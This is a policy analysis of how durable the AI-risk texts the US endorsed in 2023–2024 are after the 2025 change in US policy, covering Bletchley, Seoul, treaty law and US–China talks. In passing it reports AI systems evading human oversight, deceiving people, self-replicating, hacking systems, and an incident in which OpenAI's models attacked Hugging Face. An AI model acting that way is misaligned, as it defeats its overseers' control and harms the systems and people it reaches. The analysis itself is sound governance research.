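# The durability of the AI risk commitments Washington made in 2023–2024 after the 2025 change in US policy

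## What Washington signed in 2023 and 2024, and how such a commitment can end

Between February 2023 and November 2024 the United States joined several international texts on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), including a declaration on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), a treaty on AI and human rights, and a brief understanding on nuclear weapons. China joined about half of these texts. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, his administration turned away from the language of AI safety that Joe Biden's officials had used. In 2026 it opened its own talks with Beijing on AI risk.

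Those talks give the older texts a practical use. Diplomats usually look for agreed language, which is wording that governments have already accepted in one text and can accept again in another. A negotiator who wants a new US–China text on loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system) would like to cite an earlier text as a precedent, to show that both governments have already accepted the point. The precedent loses much of its value if the other side can reply that Washington no longer stands by it. Each text's usefulness therefore depends on what has happened to the American promise since January 2025 and, because a shared precedent needs two governments, on whether Beijing still refers to it.

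Of the texts in the table, the United States signed only the Council of Europe convention in the legal sense, although news reports usually describe governments as "signing" such texts. For most of the others, it either endorsed the text, which means that it added its name, or co-sponsored it, which means that it formally backed a draft UN resolution before the General Assembly adopted it. The table lists the Geneva talks of May 2024 as an event because the two delegations issued no joint document.

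| Text | Date | Legal form | United States | China | Loss of control or human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action (Responsible AI in the Military Domain, The Hague) | 16 February 2023 | Political commitment | Endorsed | Endorsed | Human responsibility for decisions; nothing on loss of control |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Political commitment | Endorsed | Endorsed | Yes: "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
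| UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 | 21 March 2024 | Resolution, with the force of a recommendation | Led the drafting | Co-sponsored | Human oversight; nothing on loss of control |
| Geneva talks | 14 May 2024 | Meeting without a joint text | Took part | Took part | No text |
| Seoul Declaration and Seoul ministerial statement | 21–22 May 2024 | Political commitments | Endorsed both | Endorsed neither | Yes: AI systems that could evade human oversight |
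| UN General Assembly resolution 78/311 | 1 July 2024 | Resolution, with the force of a recommendation | Co-sponsored | Led the drafting | Nothing on loss of control |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | 5 September 2024 (opening for signature) | Treaty | Signed, without ratifying | Stayed outside | Oversight requirements; nothing on loss of control |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons (Lima) | 16 November 2024 | Spoken understanding, in each side's readout | Affirmed | Affirmed | Yes: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
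| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | 20–21 November 2024 | Political commitment among government bodies | Founding member | Stayed outside | Nothing on loss of control |

A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting, and it may differ from the other side's.

The United States and China have both endorsed five of these texts, namely the military call to action, the Bletchley Declaration, the two UN resolutions and the nuclear statement. These contain little on control of AI. The Bletchley Declaration treats control as one concern among several, and the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul ministerial statement went furthest, describing systems that might evade oversight or copy themselves without human permission, but China did not sign it. Because the two governments have agreed on so little in writing,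 the status of each shared text matters more.

### Treaty and political commitment

A treaty creates legal duties between states. A state that breaks one of these duties commits a legal wrong, and a state that wants to leave the treaty has to follow the rules for withdrawal. For example, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and announced that he would consider the exit effective as soon as he gave notice. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, instead applied Article 28, under which an exit takes effect one year after the notice arrives. *President Trump Begins Second Term by Withdrawing the United States* (2025), part of the survey of American practice that Jacob Katz Cogan edits for the *American Journal of International Law*, describes both steps.

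A political commitment is a promise between governments that they do not intend to be legally binding. Trump ended one by memorandum on the same day. In 2021 the Biden administration had endorsed a plan for taxing multinational companies, worked out at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich economies. Washington never made the endorsement a binding agreement, and Congress never enacted any part of the plan. Trump's memorandum declared that his predecessor's commitments had no force or effect in the United States unless Congress adopted them. *President Trump Begins Second Term by Withdrawing the United States* classifies the memorandum as the withdrawal of a political commitment. The withdrawal required no formal notice or waiting period.

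Lawyers have only recently begun to describe such promises systematically. The International Law Commission (ILC), a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly established in 1947, took up "non-legally binding international agreements" as a topic in 2023. Its latest annual report, adopted on 30 July 2026 and issued on 14 September, covers the session at which members provisionally adopted five draft conclusions. *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026), written by an assistant to the Commission's Russian member, gives their wording. The definition covers written agreements among states and international organisations that do not "as such" create rights or duties under international law or otherwise legally bind the participants.

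The drafters also chose their vocabulary to distinguish such promises from treaties. Rolf Einar Fife (2026), who chaired the committee that prepared the text, explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that members wrote "participants" where treaty lawyers write "parties", and "adoption" where they write "conclusion". The common intention of the governments behind a text determines whether it is binding. If they stated in the text that it is not binding, that is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter, though another clause could still point the other way. If they did not, a reader has to weigh the wording and circumstances together and cannot rely on the title alone.

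By that method, the Bletchley Declaration is clearly non-binding. It uses the verbs "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and has no clause on entry into force. In a 2025 submission to the Commission, the United States explained that its drafters reserve "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts, and objected to the Commission calling non-binding texts "agreements". The Commission kept the word but added a conclusion that its use there does not affect the word's meaning in national practice. The US submission also cautions that an instrument's non-binding status "establishes only what it is not". The legal label does not show how seriously a government meant its promise.

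This is why "void" is a poor word for what may have happened to the American endorsements. Calling a treaty void, for instance because one state forced another into it by threatening war, means denying that it has the legal force it appears to have. The Bletchley Declaration never had legal force, so a later president has none to annul. It also contains no procedure for leaving, and none of the Commission's five draft conclusions deals with how a participant leaves. The change of president doesn't change who made the promise, because governments endorsed these texts in the name of their states, and in international law the United States is the same state under Trump as it was under Biden.

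This last point comes from the law of treaties and is a poor guide to American behaviour, because the promise rested on political will and is worth little if that will has gone. The promise has more value as a precedent, which depends on the record of what a government once accepted. An American disavowal would also leave China's endorsement in place. An American negotiator could still cite the Bletchley Declaration to Beijing after his own government had disowned it, though with some embarrassment.

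Non-binding texts can still have legal side effects, which is why the definition includes the words "as such". According to Fife, some Commission members pointed out that a non-binding agreement may serve as evidence of how states understand a treaty they already have. This effect looks limited for AI, since the United States and China share no treaty on the subject. It might matter for the military call to action, which refers to existing international law. The Commission has left the legal implications of such texts to later sessions.

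### What Washington has to tell Congress

An American president can make a political commitment alone. The United States told the Commission that Congress does not have to approve one, although carrying it out may require legislation. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, found in *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) that the State Department cited only Article II of the Constitution, the source of the president's own powers, for every non-binding text whose legal basis it had published up to July 2026. A successor can therefore drop a predecessor's promise without anyone's consent.

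Since 2022 Congress has had a right to see some of these texts. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 already required the Secretary of State to report binding agreements, and Congress amended it that year to cover "qualifying non-binding instruments" too. The secretary now sends Congress a monthly list with the texts and the legal authority for each, and the department publishes most of them on its website. The act is only what the Senate Foreign Relations Committee called "a basic notification and publication requirement", so reporting a text does not make it binding.

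There are two ways for a text to qualify. It may be one that "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy, or the chair or ranking member of one of the two foreign affairs committees may ask about it in writing. For the test of significance, regulations list factors to weigh:

- how important the text is to relations with another country
- whether it affects the rights or responsibilities of people in the United States
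- whether American law would have to change
- whether it brings a new commitment or risk for the whole nation
- whether Congress or the public takes an interest

Under an October 2023 State Department rule, the bureau or agency that negotiated a text assesses it first, and the Under Secretary for Political Affairs approves the monthly list.

It is unconfirmed whether the department reported the Bletchley Declaration. The timing allows it, since the department began to apply the amendment in October 2023 and governments issued the declaration on 1 November. The factors for reporting could support either answer. The declaration attracted wide public interest and included both the United States and China in one text on frontier AI, but it required no change in American law and little new action from the government. The Congressional Research Service names one AI text among its examples of reported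 instruments, a multilateral "Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy", and does not name Bletchley. Its examples are only a selection, so the omission proves little. Checking the department's published monthly files should settle the question.

If the declaration is missing from those files, a senior member of either committee could still bring it under the act by writing a letter. The top Democrat on the Senate committee wrote such a letter in April 2025 to obtain the text of arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the secretary provided the diplomatic notes with the report for May.

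The act has a larger gap for the US–China record. Congress required officials to put the substance of spoken *binding* agreements into writing, but the Congressional Research Service found no such explicit requirement for spoken non-binding ones. The 2024 nuclear statement, one of the clearest things the two governments have accepted about human control, is a spoken non-binding agreement. The two presidents affirmed it in conversation, and each government then published its own readout. It also falls outside the International Law Commission's definition, which covers only written agreements.

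The law also doesn't help readers trace how a commitment ends. In its account to the Commission, the United States listed two duties for a qualifying text: to send it to Congress after its conclusion and, with exceptions, to publish it. Neither duty covers a later decision to abandon the commitment. To find out whether an American endorsement still stands, readers have to look at what officials have said and done.

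### Four outcomes, and the evidence for each

An endorsement is *withdrawn in words* when someone with authority to speak for the US government states that the United States no longer stands by the text. The evidence would be an executive order, a presidential memorandum, an official letter or a statement on the record that names the text or plainly covers it. The tax memorandum of January 2025 meets that standard. Repealing a domestic order on AI would not, because a president can change policy at home without withdrawing a promise to foreign governments. A speech that mocks AI safety in general would not meet it either.

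A commitment is *contradicted by conduct* when the government acts against it without renouncing it, for example by voting against a UN resolution that repeats the earlier wording or by closing a body it had undertaken to support. Most of the AI texts are hard to contradict in this way because they rely on verbs like "recognise" and "encourage", which promise nothing definite. Refusing to join a later text is weaker evidence than it looks, because the government may be objecting to what the drafters added. The reasons its officials give for refusing therefore matter more than the refusal.

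A text can also be *left unused*, meaning that nobody renounces or invokes it. This outcome is the hardest to establish because the evidence is silence, which is informative only when officials had an occasion to mention the text. An example would be American officials attending a meeting on the same subject, with the same governments, and not mentioning the earlier text.

The last possibility is that officials have *restated* the commitment, perhaps under another name. If they cite the earlier text and confirm that it holds, they have clearly reaffirmed it. More often, one has to compare the two texts. The closer the wording, the stronger the case that the later drafters drew on the earlier text. If only the idea recurs, the new wording may have narrowed the commitment. For example, a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions does not restate a pledge about AI systems in general,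 even if both contain the words "human control".

These outcomes can overlap. A government can repeat a promise one year and break it the next.

### Two earlier cases

According to the United States, this happened to a promise that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015. Each pledged that his government would not conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. They announced this political commitment at a press conference, and each side set it out in a published summary. Two months later, the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, put a similar sentence in their communiqué.

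The pledge then survived a change of party in Washington. In October 2017, in Trump's first term, American and Chinese officials said at a dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity that they would continue to carry out what the two presidents had agreed in 2015. By December 2018 the same administration was accusing Beijing of breaking the pledge, as federal prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with a long hacking campaign that they tied to China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied it. Neither side withdrew, and Washington had a reason to stay in, since it could hardly accuse Beijing of breaking a promise that Washington itself had renounced. This precedent is encouraging for the AI texts because it shows a Trump administration keeping a predecessor's political commitment with China when it found the commitment useful.

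By contrast, the United States announced its withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal and acted on it at once. In July 2015 Iran had agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The State Department told Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, that nobody had signed it and that it rested on political commitments. On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving, ended American participation by memorandum and ordered the sanctions reimposed. The withdrawal required no vote in Congress.

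The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, but it is still listed as a participant in resolution 2231, with which the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in 2015. In 2020 the Trump administration relied on that listing when it tried to restore the old UN sanctions, a step open only to participants. Most Council members rejected the argument because the United States had already left. Trump's second administration nevertheless signed another non-binding agreement with Iran, the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, on 17 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service lists it among the non-binding instruments that the State Department has reported.

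## The change in US policy from January 2025

### The orders of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on subjects from diversity to offshore drilling. One of them was Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, which Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. That order was domestic and separate from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued two days later. Trump's list of revocations contains no international text on AI, although he disowned the OECD tax commitment and ordered withdrawal from the Paris Agreement the same day.

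The omission might mean that the White House was content to leave the AI texts in place, since the tax memorandum shows that it could disown a predecessor's promise. It is at least as likely that officials never looked them up, because the AI endorsements required almost nothing of the United States.

Trump reported the revocation to Congress on 17 March 2025, in a letter that the House printed with the order as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He cited the laws that govern national emergencies, which applied because Biden's AI order had amended a 2015 order on cyberattacks that rests on a declared emergency. Those laws do not cover political commitments, so the lack of a similar letter about the AI commitments is not evidence that they still stand.

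Three days after the revocation, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, so that agency heads could suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. The instructions for this review do not mention foreign governments and fit domestic rules much better than an endorsement made abroad, although a lawyer might try to stretch the phrase "other actions" to cover one. The goal of dominance does not contradict anything definite in the earlier texts, because a government can seek the lead in a technology and still accept that it is dangerous.

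### The refusal in Paris

The new administration first had to decide on an international AI text at the AI Action Summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 as the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Safety had lost its place on the agenda before the Americans arrived. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to talk about opportunity and investment. "Action" therefore replaced "safety" in the summit's name.

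The closing statement deals mostly with access to AI, jobs, energy and the environment. The full text, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, has one short paragraph on trust and safety. In it, the signatories "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits in international cooperation on AI safety and note the voluntary commitments launched there. Elsewhere they acknowledge the UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI. They do not mention loss of control.

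China endorsed the statement, which praised the Seoul summit, though it had not endorsed either of that summit's two texts. Counts of the signatories vary. The Canadian page lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission, while CSIS counts 61 countries and blocs and Climate Action counts 63 signatories. The total may have grown after the summit, since the French president's office said more countries might join, according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*.

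The United States did not sign the statement and, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, declined to give its reasons. CSIS wrote that the Americans reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If so, they objected to what the French hosts had added and had no particular objection to the sentence about Bletchley and Seoul. Washington passed up an easy chance to praise those summits, but it did not withdraw from the declarations it had endorsed there.

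Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, also refused to sign the Paris statement, but this did not withdraw it from the Bletchley Declaration. A refusal to sign a new text therefore proves little about a government's commitment to an older one. Britain's stated reasons were nearly the opposite of Washington's. It wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and a better answer to "harder questions" about national security. Twycross (2025), a government minister, repeated both points in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July and added that Britain had agreed with much of the statement. British officials may have had other motives. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it hard to pinpoint anything in the statement that the government could disagree with. LBC's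 *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street gave a vaguer explanation, citing the government's position on "opportunity and security".

CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious.

Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris is better evidence of what Washington was rejecting. Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* that Vance told the summit he had not come to talk about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago" at Bletchley, but about "AI opportunity". The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Vance had the standing to withdraw the American endorsement in the speech, but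 he dismissed Bletchley's theme without explicitly doing so.

Vance's specific complaints were about the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and its data protection regulation. He also warned that hasty legislation could kill the industry. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a favourable commentary from a free-market think tank, interprets the speech as a rejection of European-style precautionary regulation. The Bletchley Declaration contains no rules of that kind. Vance's refusal to work with authoritarian regimes that "weaponize" AI for censorship and surveillance was more of a problem for joint texts with China. Nineteen months later, Trump agreed with Xi to set up a channel for AI incidents.

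### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under Biden the institute's job had been to understand and define the risks of AI systems and to offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives the new mandate in full. CAISI's tasks are to:

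- serve as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security
- compare American systems with those of adversaries, and look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in the adversaries' systems
- develop guidelines and voluntary standards with the rest of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses it
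- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments

The same agency therefore continued to test models for dangerous capabilities on a voluntary basis, but the range of risks and the purpose of the testing changed. Lutnick's department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not among the examples, though "such as" leaves the list open, and a model that escaped its operators' control during a test would presumably count as a demonstration. Still, an official who wanted to drop the subject could cite the word "demonstrable", since in mid-2025 most of the evidence on loss of control came from contrived experiments.

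Observers disagreed about how much the new name meant. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The mandate partly supports both views. The laboratory work is recognisably the same, but the instruction on foreign regulation gives a testing body a diplomatic task that works against the cooperation Washington promised in 2023 and 2024. The instruction does not quite break a promise, because none of the earlier texts obliged the United States to accept any foreign rule.

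### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the action plan on 23 July 2025. The plan contains evidence of both hostility to the earlier texts and continuity with them. The table compares four of its sections. The headings come from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, with one shortened, and the contents come from the full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

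| Section of the plan | The problem, according to the plan | Instructions to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies | Too many international efforts bring burdensome regulation, vague "codes of conduct" or standards shaped by Chinese companies | The State and Commerce departments argue in those bodies for rules that favour innovation and reflect American values |
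| Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models | The most powerful systems may soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | CAISI tests frontier models in partnership with their developers |
| Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs | Experts often cannot explain why a model produced an output, so its behaviour is hard to predict | The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, starts a programme on these problems with CAISI and the National Science Foundation |
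| Invest in Biosecurity | AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens | Federally funded laboratories use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and customers |

The AI Action Plan's section on international bodies lists the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20, among others. It directs American diplomats to argue within these bodies, and does not call for leaving any of them or disowning anything they have adopted. It does not mention the AI summits. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, identified opposition to Chinese influence as a recurring theme of the plan, above all in international organisations. An American diplomat following the plan would therefore have trouble citing with approval the UN resolution that China drafted in 2024, even though Washington co-sponsored it.

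The plan's treatment of risk is close to what the United States had accepted at Bletchley. The declaration named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern, and the plan puts CAISI's evaluators to work on both. Its passage on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which is much the same worry that led governments to write about control in 2023. But the stated purpose of the research is to let the armed forces and other agencies use AI in high-stakes work, where unpredictable systems are of little use. Research on control systems might help prevent loss of control whatever the motive behind it, but the plan does not assure other governments that the United States regards loss of control as a shared danger.

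The plan does reject earlier content in one area, telling NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide for companies on managing AI risk. The Bletchley Declaration lists disinformation among the risks that frontier AI may amplify. NIST can change its guide without breaking an international promise, but an American negotiator who accepted the Bletchley wording on disinformation today would contradict the plan's instruction to NIST.

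Of the four sections, only the one on biosecurity anticipates international adoption of a safety measure. Once the screening tools mature, according to the plan, it will be essential to work "with allies and partners" so that other countries adopt them, but the plan does not count China as an ally or partner.

### Trump's remarks and the White House accord in 2026

For almost a year after the plan, the administration largely left frontier developers alone. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump ordered a voluntary system in June 2026 under which the government can examine frontier models before their release, apparently because of their growing ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Several heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, then called for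 more government oversight.

Trump's first answers were scornful. On 14 September he wrote that the "only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" was a strong and smart president, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). In the same post he took credit for having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, so he was not objecting to government intervention as such. That month he also told a conference in Los Angeles by telephone that AI would not be taking over the world, adding, "The whole thing is a hoax," according to the Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. This remark is his most direct contradiction of the earlier texts, because governments at Bletchley had treated problems of control as a serious possibility. But he was speaking off the cuff and did not mention the declaration.

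On 26 September, after three days of talks with Xi in Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The two governments had just agreed to the incident channel and to a dialogue on AI risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as saying that the United States led China by at least a year and meant to keep the lead. No text that Washington endorsed in 2023 or 2024 required it to slow development, so the remark does not retract any commitment from those years. Beijing can infer from it, however, that a proposal to limit the speed of development would probably fail.

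Three days later Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary text. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarised it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor and no single method of testing. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

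The accord's wording matters more here than its procedures. Companies are to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Governments also used the word "alignment" when they wrote about control at Bletchley, but the term is common among AI developers, so its presence in the accord doesn't show that anyone consulted the Bletchley declaration. Because the other signatories are companies, the accord cannot reaffirm a promise to foreign governments. Trump did, however, put his signature to the idea that a frontier model may act in ways its makers did not intend, two weeks after he told the country that a strong president was all the control AI needed.

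On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in their correspondence and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. Officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition of the new term. Every text from 2023 and 2024 is about "artificial intelligence", so an American official who wants to reuse agreed language now has to replace that term. Until the two governments agree on what SI covers, either could argue that an earlier promise about AI applies to SI or that it does not. According to Crowell & Moring, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy and gave it 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, which makes the report due in early February 2027.

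Trump's tone softened again in November, after Democrats won the midterm elections. "I don't mind guardrails," he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, provided that they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), a report on the interview, described this as some openness to safeguards but found its extent unclear. Trump also claimed that China has no guardrails. China has imposed strict rules on content and algorithms, as The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper, noted in its coverage of that month's APEC summit. China had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States, and Trump could have cited that endorsement if he wanted to hold Beijing to a commitment.

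On 19 November Trump told the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, chaired by Xi: "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI." WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026), an Associated Press report, opened its account of his AI remarks with this statement. The Daily Jagran also quoted the preceding sentences, in which he called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and said that "we have to be very careful in managing those". The speech does not plainly cover the earlier texts, because a political commitment isn't regulation in the usual sense. "Anything to control" SI is much broader and, taken literally, would rule out even the accord, so he probably meant control by international bodies.

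### Substance or vocabulary

All this can be read as a rejection of the earlier texts' claims about risk. Vance's contempt for "hand-wringing", the hoax remark, the absence of loss of control from CAISI's mandate and the deletion of references to misinformation from NIST's guide all support this reading. On this reading, the testing that survived is ordinary national security work to find out what American and Chinese systems can do, and does not stem from Bletchley.

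The alternative reading is that the administration rejected the vocabulary and the forums but kept much of the substance. This explains more of what officials did. An administration that thought the dangers imaginary would have had little reason to keep a testing body, fund research on control, arrange to examine models before their release or ask companies to watch for models that hack. It dropped "safety" from the institute's name and later dropped "artificial" from the name of the technology. It did not sign the Paris statement, which listed many multilateral bodies, but later dealt with Beijing directly.

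The reading that the change is one of vocabulary also has a weakness. In the earlier texts, governments mainly promised to work together on the risks they described, often through the summits and UN bodies that the administration now distrusts. Rejecting those forums therefore means abandoning part of what was promised. The United States can test frontier models at home for years without keeping any of its promises to other governments. American policy has also stopped addressing some of the risks under any name, most clearly disinformation.

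In talks with Beijing, an American official could defend wording on cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act outside their instructions without mentioning Biden, because it has a basis in the administration's own documents. Wording on inclusion or a larger role for the UN has no such basis, even where the United States accepted it in 2024. The record on loss of control is mixed. The administration funds research on it and has signed an accord that touches on it, but Trump has also called a machine takeover a hoax, and Beijing could cite either position.

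## The Bletchley Declaration and the AI summits that followed

The Bletchley Declaration is the only text in which both the United States and China accepted that a frontier AI system might fail to follow human intentions. Governments adopted it at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as endorsers. New Zealand added its name in October 2024.

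### The passage on frontier AI

The declaration's agreed language on control is in a single paragraph. In it, governments defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm, whose capabilities match or exceed those of "today's most advanced models". The declaration dates from November 2023, so on a literal reading the definition covers every leading model released since then.

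The Bletchley Declaration names two sources of "substantial risks", intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the degree to which a system does what people want. The signatory governments said these risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what frontier AI models can do, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. They also accepted that there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

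The Bletchley Declaration says less about loss of control than later summaries suggest. It does not use the phrase "loss of control". It says only that risks "may" arise from "issues of control", which could mean anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a system that nobody can stop. The unintentional catastrophe it mentions could also come from an ordinary malfunction, but that sentence closely follows the one about control, and it is natural to read them together. An American or Chinese official could fairly cite the passage to show that both governments took the possibility seriously in 2023. The passage does not show what the two governments had agreed to do about it.

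### What governments promised to do

Most of the declaration states shared beliefs, and its sentence on testing is no exception. Governments affirmed that the developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including by testing and evaluating them. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting harmful capabilities, but did not promise to require any of this.

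The promises of action are in four sentences with the words "we resolve". In these, governments undertook to:

- work together to ensure that AI is safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible
- intensify their cooperation on the risks of frontier AI and extend it to more countries, including through future summits
- support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety"
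- keep up a global dialogue and continue research on frontier AI safety

The signatories also set themselves an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and writing national policies in response. The declaration allows that countries' approaches to those policies "may differ based on national circumstances". The signatories expected to meet again in 2024, but the declaration contains no other deadline, no budget and no means of checking compliance.

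A government can claim to be keeping most of these promises if it attends the summits and funds some safety research at home. The United States has done both since January 2025, despite its refusal in Paris. The promise of shared scientific work is specific enough to compare with American conduct. The best evidence is how Washington has treated the International AI Safety Report, the main scientific project to come out of Bletchley.

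### The wording on control in Seoul and New Delhi

Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024 and issued two texts on successive days. Ten countries and the European Union endorsed the leaders' declaration of 21 May, according to the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The endorsers included the United States but not China. The leaders said they were building on the work at Bletchley, but their declaration did not mention catastrophic harm or control. It treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals.

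They attached an annex on the science of AI safety. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), as the annex is titled, acknowledges a separate chair's statement on safety testing from the leaders' session at Bletchley. That chair's statement is not part of the Bletchley Declaration, so China's endorsement doesn't cover it.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued the next day, is far more precise about control. Ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", which covers both what a model could do if asked and what it tends to do unprompted. Their examples were models that get round their safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt themselves "without explicit human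 approval or permission". They accepted the need to prevent "misalignment". They also planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Trump had been back in office for three weeks when that summit opened.

Twenty-seven countries and the European Union endorsed the Seoul ministerial statement. China is not among the signatories listed in the text or in the UK government's press release, although Asia Business Daily counted it among the countries at the ministers' session. China's absence from the list is not enough to show that it objected to the passage on control, because Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing. Still, an American official cannot tell Beijing that it has already accepted the summits' clearest description of loss of control.

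The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026, and this time the United States and China both endorsed the declaration. Both are on the list of endorsers that an Indian embassy posted with the text (AI Impact Summit, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that both had endorsed the non-binding declaration when it came out late on Saturday, a day after most people expected it. The number of endorsers seems to have grown afterwards. The Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations, the embassy's list has one more country, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 endorsers in all.

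| Text | United States and China | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Both endorsed | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Developers' responsibility for "safety testing"; nothing on timing |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | United States only | No | No | No |
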